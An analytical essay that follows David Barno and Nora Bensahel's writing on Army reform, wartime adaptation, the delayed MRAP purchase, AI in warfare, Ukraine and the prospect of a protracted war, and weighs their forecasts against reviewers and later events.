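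Bensahel and Barno thought nobody could predict the threats of "the day after tomorrow", from 2025 to 2040 and beyond, so the Army had to become easier to change. They wanted officers to accept more risk, defer less to rank and stop distrusting intellectuals. According to the American Security Project's *Event Recap*, they illustrated the problem at the launch with a small example, Army guidance telling soldiers to look both ways before crossing the street while playing Pokémon Go.

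They also wanted up to three brigades to experiment freely with new equipment and tactics. By 2040, robots with artificial intelligence might evacuate the wounded or provide covering fire, and software could help staffs analyze a mission faster and, once a human had decided, send out orders faster. Soldiers would be able to move in and out of the Army during a career, and fixed retirement ages might disappear. This partly answers Vandergriff's complaint, because it would loosen the career system for everyone, not just for generals.

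The advice on tanks reversed an earlier position. In 2011 Barno, Bensahel and Sharp wrote that the force had too many heavy armored units and should move more into the reserves. Five years later Barno warned that the Army had lost its ability to fight a major power, Defense Daily reported. Russia's attack on Ukraine is a good reason for the change, but it also shows how quickly a ten-year budget plan can go out of date. *Hard Choices* had at least allowed for surprise by favoring cuts that the country could undo.

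One of their proposals soon became reality. The Army had been breaking up combat brigades to send small teams of trainers abroad, which left the rest of each brigade unready to fight. Barno and Bensahel wanted permanent advisory brigades made up mostly of officers and sergeants, who could also form the core of new units if the Army had to expand. They say they took the idea to senior Army officials several months before General Mark Milley, the Army's chief of staff, announced in January 2016 that he was considering it. The first such brigade went to Afghanistan in 2018. Barno and Bensahel may well have helped bring this about, but John Nagl, then a serving officer, had proposed a permanent corps of advisers in a 2007 CNAS paper.

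The report is weakest on funding. Most of its recommendations would increase spending, and the savings Barno and Bensahel identified come mainly from headquarters and bases. They had been asking Congress to close bases since at least 2013.

### Strategic Outpost and the people in uniform

Barno and Bensahel started Strategic Outpost in January 2015 and have written more than 85 columns, partly to work out ideas for longer pieces. *The Future of the Army* cites several of the columns in its notes, and War on the Rocks' *What Does the Future Hold for the U.S. Army?* (2016) said readers had already had a first look at some of the findings. They have also written lighter columns, including a summer reading list and one on movies. The column was monthly in 2018 but has slowed considerably since then, with only ten pieces listed on War on the Rocks' author page between September 2021 and March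 2025.

Two of their articles on military personnel appeared in both *The Atlantic* and Defense One. In the first, they asked whether the military could win wars if it kept losing talented officers. The Pentagon feared at the time that its rigid personnel system was driving future leaders away, and Barno's four-star acquaintance had made a similar complaint in 2013.

In the second article they supported opening every part of the military to women. They argued that future wars would depend more on out-thinking enemies than on overpowering them, so the services needed talent from the whole population. Opponents pointed to physical strength. In a 2015 Marine Corps trial, all-male teams did better than mixed ones on 69 percent of tasks. Such averages support strict standards for each job, but they don't justify excluding a woman who meets them. The Pentagon opened all combat posts to women that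 December.

"When America's All-Volunteer Force Loses a War" appeared in September 2021, five weeks after the Taliban took Kabul. Many of the Americans who fought in Vietnam were draftees, but the draft ended in 1973, and all the US troops who served in Afghanistan had volunteered. Barno had once held the top command in Afghanistan, so he knew the war unusually well and had a personal stake in how Americans explained the defeat. Earlier, in *Building Better Generals*, he, Bensahel and their co-authors wrote that the failure to win decisively in Iraq and Afghanistan raised "questions about US generalship", though they did not blame generals alone.

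Their column "Addressing the U.S. Military Recruiting Crisis" followed in March 2023, after the Army had fallen about 15,000 recruits short of its goal of 60,000 in the previous fiscal year. Bensahel and Barno had anticipated part of the problem in 2016, when they noted that only 29 percent of Americans aged 17 to 24 qualified for service. They proposed shorter enlistments and a civilian volunteer corps for people who wanted to help but could not meet the entry requirements.

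The Army took a different approach for many of those people by opening a preparatory course in 2022 to help applicants meet its academic and fitness standards. A substantial share of recruits later came through the course. The Army met a lower goal of 55,000 recruits in fiscal year 2024, then reached its 2025 goal of 61,000 in June, four months early. The recruiting crisis of 2023 had eased by mid-2025, although the pool of qualified young people remained small.

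"Rough Seas Ahead: Steering the Military Profession" came out on March 4, 2025. Scholars call officership a profession because officers have expert knowledge, set standards for one another and, in a democracy, serve elected leaders of any party. Eleven days earlier, President Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Pentagon announced the removal of other senior officers. Given the timing, Barno and Bensahel probably had those dismissals in mind. In April 2026, "Rough Seas Ahead" was still the latest column on their War on the Rocks page.

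## Wartime adaptation, artificial intelligence and future war

When *The Future of the Army* came out in September 2016, Bensahel said the Army had to prepare seriously for "whatever the next big war is", according to the Atlantic Council's *Preparing for the Next Big War*. She and Barno spent the next four years on the problem of how to prepare without knowing what that war will be, first teaching a class on how militaries adapt and then writing *Adaptation Under Fire: How Militaries Change in Wartime*, which Oxford University Press published in 2020.

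### The argument of *Adaptation Under Fire*

Robert Gates, defense secretary from 2006 to 2011, said that since Vietnam the United States had "never once gotten it right" when predicting its next war. Barno and Bensahel (2020) start from that remark in *Falling into the Adaptation Gap*, their summary of the book. They point out that in early 2001 a twenty-year war in Afghanistan was unimaginable. Yet a military can't wait for a war to begin before it buys weapons, writes doctrine and trains officers, because these take years. It has to prepare for the war it expects and be ready to discover that it was wrong. They follow the British historian Michael Howard, who thought that what matters is the "capacity to get it right quickly when the moment arrives".

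Bensahel and David Barno use the term "adaptation gap" (some reviewers write "adaptability gap") for the difference between the war a military predicted and the war it gets. To close the gap, a military must change as fast as the war requires. Marlow, in *Adaptation Under Fire*, a review for the Australian Army, explains that they distinguish adaptation from innovation because innovators have plenty of time but few resources, while a military adapting in wartime has the resources but little time.

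Barno and Bensahel think a military's ability to adapt in wartime depends on doctrine, technology and leadership. On doctrine, they compare Germany with France at the start of the Second World War, and Israel with Egypt in 1973. They care less about whether an army started with the right doctrine than whether that doctrine let officers use their initiative. Israel, for instance, lost many tanks and aircraft to Egyptian missiles in the first days of the 1973 war, but its commanders changed their tactics and crossed the Suez Canal within ten days. On technology, they examine how well armies modified their tanks, and they blame the institution rather than the crews for failures to adapt the American Sherman. They consider leadership the most important factor because good leaders can make up for poor doctrine or equipment, while neither of those can make up for poor leaders.

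Barno and Bensahel believe the gap is growing. China and Russia are challenging the United States again, while Iran, North Korea and various armed groups remain dangerous, so American planners have more possible wars to prepare for. A war with an advanced enemy would extend to satellites and computer networks, where nobody has yet fought on a large scale. New technology also spreads faster. Radio took 38 years to reach 50 million users, while the phone game Pokémon Go took 19 days. American planners have a harder job than their rivals, who can prepare for one main enemy and choose when to attack.

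The Pokémon Go comparison is weak, because the game only needed phones that people already owned, while a new weapon needs a factory, trained crews and a budget. Iraq also counts against the claim that nobody can predict wars, since Bensahel's team at RAND had found that some planners foresaw much of the disorder. Faster adaptation would have helped later, but the first mistake in Iraq was to ignore those planners' accurate forecast.

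The two writers found that troops and junior officers adapted well in Iraq and Afghanistan. In early 2002, Apache pilots in the Afghan mountains worked out how to support infantry at close range with a helicopter built for attacks deep behind enemy lines. The writers found "abysmal failures" at higher levels. General George Casey, who commanded in Iraq from 2004 to 2007, did not rethink his basic assumptions as security collapsed. The Army repeatedly refused to buy Palantir's intelligence software for its troops in Afghanistan because the software threatened the Army's own, less effective system, even though Marine and special operations units were using Palantir's successfully.

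### The long wait for mine-resistant vehicles

Their best-known example of institutional failure is the mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicle (MRAP), a heavy armored truck that sits high off the ground so that less of a blast from below reaches the crew. Lamb, Schmidt and Fitzsimmons (2009) give the detailed history in *MRAPs, Irregular Warfare, and Pentagon Reform*.

By June 2003, three months after the invasion, homemade bombs were the Iraqi insurgents' main weapon, and by December they caused about half of American combat deaths. Only 2 percent of the Army's 110,000 Humvees had armor when the war began. Soldiers added scrap metal, plywood and sandbags to the rest. The Army sent armor kits and raised production of armored Humvees from 51 a month in August 2003 to 400 a month by September 2004. As the armor arrived, insurgents began burying large bombs in the road to attack the Humvee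 from underneath, where it is weakest.

On February 17, 2005, a Marine commander sent the Pentagon an urgent request for mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs), which manufacturers already sold. At the end of March, the Marine Corps' senior leaders heard a strong case for buying them immediately. The Corps' second-in-command ordered a study for the next meeting, but nobody presented one. The Corps decided to wait for a future vehicle that would combine protection with mobility, and the Army was even less interested in MRAPs.

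Commanders tried again in May and July 2006, asking for 1,185 vehicles in all. This time the Pentagon approved the request, and a purchasing program began in November. But in March 2007 General Robert Magnus of the Marines told Congress that the services had not funded MRAPs, though he said the vehicles might cut casualties by as much as two-thirds. Two months later Gates made them the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. By December 2008, almost four years after the first formal request, there were 10,000 in Iraq. Most had arrived in the previous eighteen months.

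Roadside bombs caused almost 60 percent of American casualties in Iraq in November 2007 and about 5 percent just over a year later. MRAPs don't fully explain the drop, since violence of every kind was falling by then, after the United States had sent more troops and made deals with Sunni tribes. Lamb and colleagues also estimated that if the Pentagon had acted on the 2005 request and everything else had stayed the same, 2,612 Americans would have died through 2008 instead of 4,221. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because insurgents responded to heavier armor with bigger bombs.

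The objections to the vehicles were reasonable. An MRAP cost between $600,000 and more than $1 million, compared with about $200,000 for an armored Humvee. It was also less stable and could not fit down narrow streets. Barry McCaffrey, a retired general, called it "the wrong vehicle, too late". But Pentagon specialists had been recommending MRAPs for Iraqi forces since early in the war, so ignorance of their value doesn't explain the delay.

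Lamb and colleagues mainly blame the process by which the services and the Joint Staff decide what the forces need. The purchasing system, which usually gets the blame, worked quickly once it had an order and the money. This fits one of the main obstacles to adaptation that Barno and Bensahel list, which is that commanders in the field care about today's fight while the services are responsible for the forces of the future. The services did not expect to want a fleet of heavy trucks after Iraq. The Pentagon did try to defeat roadside bombs, giving a new organization $12.4 billion for the task between 2006 and 2008, but that organization concentrated on finding the bombs and their makers and had no authority to buy vehicles.

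### Twenty recommendations

The book ends with twenty recommendations. Greenwald (2021) describes the main ones in *Adaptation Under Fire*, a review for the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. Barno and Bensahel want adaptability added to the official principles of war, the short list of ideas such as surprise and simplicity that American officers learn. They also want major exercises to include free play, in which the opposing side can depart from the script and win. Units should practice without satellites or computer networks, and all new equipment should work without them. The Pentagon should bring back small offices that field equipment quickly and hold a yearly contest in rapid adaptation. Officers' evaluations should include a rating for adaptability, and more officers should attend civilian graduate schools.

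Such changes would probably produce commanders who notice sooner that a plan is failing, but it's much less clear that the changes would have gotten MRAPs to Iraq faster. Marine commanders noticed the problem and asked for the right vehicle, but their superiors at home turned them down. The quick-fielding offices come closest to a remedy, but the Pentagon's organization for countering roadside bombs was similar and could do little about armor. The services acted when Congress and a defense secretary forced them to, so an office of this kind needs the power to overrule them, or the backing of someone who has that power.

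### What the reviewers made of it

In *Army Must Innovate in Times of Conflict*, Carafano (2020), a retired Army officer at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the book "magisterial" and recommended it to every military professional. But he thought a good deal was missing from the historical chapters, which he said relied mostly on other scholars' work, some of it out of date, and neglected training. Barno and Bensahel do discuss training later, when they criticize exercises for predictable scenarios. Carafano also wanted more on pressures from outside the military, and Casey's case supports his point. Lamb and colleagues note that civilian leaders who hoped to bring troops home encouraged Casey's strategy of pulling American forces back and pushing Iraqi forces forward. A general who had rethought that strategy would also have had to persuade Washington.

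In a favorable review, Greenwald described the book's examples as "necessarily selective", and that selectivity limits what the book can prove. Cases already famous as successes or failures are good for explaining how adaptation works, but they can't establish how often the U.S. military adapts, or whether doctrine, technology and leadership matter more than money or a weak enemy. Barno and Bensahel's conclusion that American forces may not be adaptable enough is therefore a judgment by two experienced observers rather than a finding that follows from the cases alone.

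Greenwald disagreed with Barno and Bensahel mainly about military schools, which they want to be more rigorous and to fail some students. He replied that the Joint Advanced Warfighting School, where he teaches, already assesses students more than 40 times and routinely fails colonels. He also thought it illogical to compare war colleges with a selective graduate school like SAIS, whose students are about 26 and have two years' work experience. He is right that the students differ, but everyone in the dispute was defending the kind of school that employed them.

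James Kennedy, an Air Force captain writing for Air University Press, complained that *Adaptation under Fire* deals mainly with the Army and leaves out good examples from the sea and air. The book argues that most future wars will still be decided by control of land and the people who live there, which is the reason for its focus. That may be true of wars in general, but a war with China over Taiwan, which American planners worry about most, would depend heavily on ships, aircraft and missiles. The book's warnings about space and computer networks also go well beyond its evidence, which comes largely from ground combat.

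Barno's own command in Afghanistan complicates some of the book's judgments. The book criticizes General David McKiernan, who commanded there in 2008 and 2009, for not adapting his strategy. Kennedy found the criticism more convincing because it came from a former commander. Barno knew what the job demanded, but he was also judging a successor in a war where his own record was open to debate. The book also praises provincial reconstruction teams, small groups of soldiers and civilians who worked on local government and rebuilding. Barno had greatly expanded these teams in Afghanistan. His involvement doesn't make the praise or the criticism wrong, but it is a good reason to check both against accounts by people who weren't involved, and to value Bensahel's part in the research. Barno and Bensahel don't discuss the issue in their War on the Rocks summary.

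In November 2024 the head of the Australian Army, Lieutenant General Simon Stuart, said he was "not assured" that his force could win a battle of adaptation in a major regional war. Marlow recommends the book to Australian officers for this reason, especially its advice on educating leaders and writing flexible doctrine. The same concern may help explain why Bensahel was chosen for the Keogh Chair.

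### The 2018 forecast about artificial intelligence

Two years before the book, Barno and Bensahel set out what they expected of new technology in their column "War in the Fourth Industrial Revolution". The phrase is Klaus Schwab's. Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, used it for the period since about 2000, in which digital technology has begun to merge with the physical and biological worlds. They predicted five changes to warfare:

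- Fighting would spread to space and computer networks, and losses there would cripple forces on land, at sea and in the air.
- Artificial intelligence and robots would speed up military operations, perhaps beyond what humans could follow.
- Cheap weapons would return in large numbers. The analyst T.X. Hammes had argued that swarms of drones might favor defenders, since it is easier to keep an enemy out of an area than to operate there.
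- New high-end weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and railguns, would strike faster and farther. China could adopt them more easily because it had fewer old systems to maintain.
- Secret technologies would appear for the first time during the war itself.

The forecast about cheap weapons has held up very well. The forecast about high-end weapons has a mixed record. Russia has fired hypersonic missiles at Ukraine, but the U.S. Navy gave up on its railgun in 2021. The prediction of secret weapons is so open-ended that hardly anything could disprove it.

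On AI, they wrote that an effective response might require "taking humans out of the decision cycle". They called it "fraught with moral peril" to let machines decide to kill people, but thought an army might have to do so to survive. The reasoning is that if one side's machines can find and hit targets in seconds, an opponent who stops to ask a human will lose, so each side has a reason to remove the human even if both would rather not. This went considerably further than *The Future of the Army*, two years earlier, in which they had expected software to send out orders faster only after a human had decided.

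Elsewhere in the same column, they urged the U.S. military to buy "masses of autonomous drones". They didn't say whether these would be autonomous weapons, able to select and attack targets without a further human decision, or which decisions are too fast for people. Their argument is strong for missile defense, where a crew has seconds to react, and much weaker for a planned strike on a building, which can usually wait. Even in missile defense, automation has killed friendly crews. In 2003, American Patriot batteries, running largely on automatic, shot down a British jet and a U.S. Navy jet over Iraq, killing three aircrew (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*).

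The 2026 war on Iran offers an early comparison with the column's 2018 forecast. American forces used AI to combine intelligence, help rank targets and assemble strike packages, according to CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Anthropic's language model Claude, working through Palantir's Maven system, generated and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, Kane and Chaudhry report. Humans remained in the decision cycle, at least formally. U.S. targeting doctrine calls for positive identification, an estimate of civilian harm and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. But with so many targets in a day, reviewers may have had little time to do more than agree.

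In *Adaptation Under Fire*, Barno and Bensahel fault the Army for refusing Palantir's software for too long. By 2026, however, the Pentagon required its offices to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of release, and Kane and Chaudhry argue that it lacked the staff to test them properly. In the most recent public test results, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Barno and Bensahel worried mostly about militaries adopting tools too slowly, but a military can evidently also adopt them too quickly.

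Bensahel seems to have written little about AI since 2018. In 2020, she and Barno listed it among the technologies that make the next war hard to predict, but AI appears in none of the later column titles on her War on the Rocks author page. No public statement by her has turned up on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or on loss of control over AI.

### Ukraine, Gaza and the prospect of a long war

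Large wars in Europe and the Middle East let Barno and Bensahel compare their expectations with actual fighting. In *Learning from Real Wars* (2023), they thought it was too early for firm lessons but saw three areas where U.S. forces might be unready.

One was fighting in big cities. Israeli troops in Gaza City were clearing buildings and tunnels among a population of 1.1 million, and Bensahel and her co-author asked when an American infantry battalion had last cleared a hospital or a skyscraper. They wrote that the U.S. military had not fought a battle in a major urban center since Vietnam in 1968. Fallujah, where Marines fought house to house in 2004, is a possible counterexample, though it was a much smaller city.

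They also argued that the Air Force needed a new idea of air superiority. Over the front lines in Ukraine, cheap drones controlled the "air littoral", the space between the ground and the altitudes where crewed aircraft fly. Expensive fighters could do little about them, and to a soldier on the ground a $200 drone is as deadly as a bomb from a jet. This was close to their 2018 prediction about cheap weapons in large numbers. Because human pilots steered most of these drones, their use did not test the prediction about machines deciding to kill.

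Their last concern was private companies that had in effect become combatants. Ukraine's forces depended on Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet network. If Musk cut them off, the U.S. government could hold hearings or, in an extreme case, nationalize the network, but it had few other options. They also asked whether Russia could lawfully attack the satellites, and whether Washington would then have to protect or compensate the company. They left both questions open because they were not lawyers.

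A year later, Barno and Bensahel (2024), in *America is Not Prepared for a Protracted War*, turned from how armies fight to how long they can keep fighting. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, American factories made 14,000 standard 155-millimeter artillery shells a month. Ukraine was soon firing as many as 8,000 a day, which would use up a month's production in less than two days. After almost three years and several billion dollars, the Army expected to reach 70,000 to 80,000 a month, about a third of what Ukraine would fire at that peak rate.

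These figures show a gap in the book's theory. Barno and Bensahel had described wartime adaptation as a problem for a military with enough resources but too little time. In a long war, the United States could also run short of shells, ships and trained people, and officers' ingenuity can't make up for a lack of shipyards.

People might be the hardest to replace. Army planners assume 24,000 casualties a month in a major war, and the two writers thought the country should seriously consider a draft. They cited research by Katherine Kuzminski and Taren Sylvester, who found that the first 100,000 draftees would take more than six months to arrive under the best assumptions and more than three and a half years under worse ones. The recruits would then need at least 12 weeks of training before going overseas, and the Army had only two installations for mobilizing troops. Supplies would also be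 at risk because they would travel on civilian railways and on commercial ships, which the military has too few warships and aircraft to escort.

An enemy could also attack the United States itself, most easily through its computer networks. State governors would then want the National Guard at home to protect ports and help civilians, while commanders overseas would need it to replace their losses. A president has the legal power to send the Guard abroad, but Barno and Bensahel doubted that any president would do so during a long blackout at home. They advised war planners to prepare for campaigns in which some or all of the expected Guard and reserve units never arrive.
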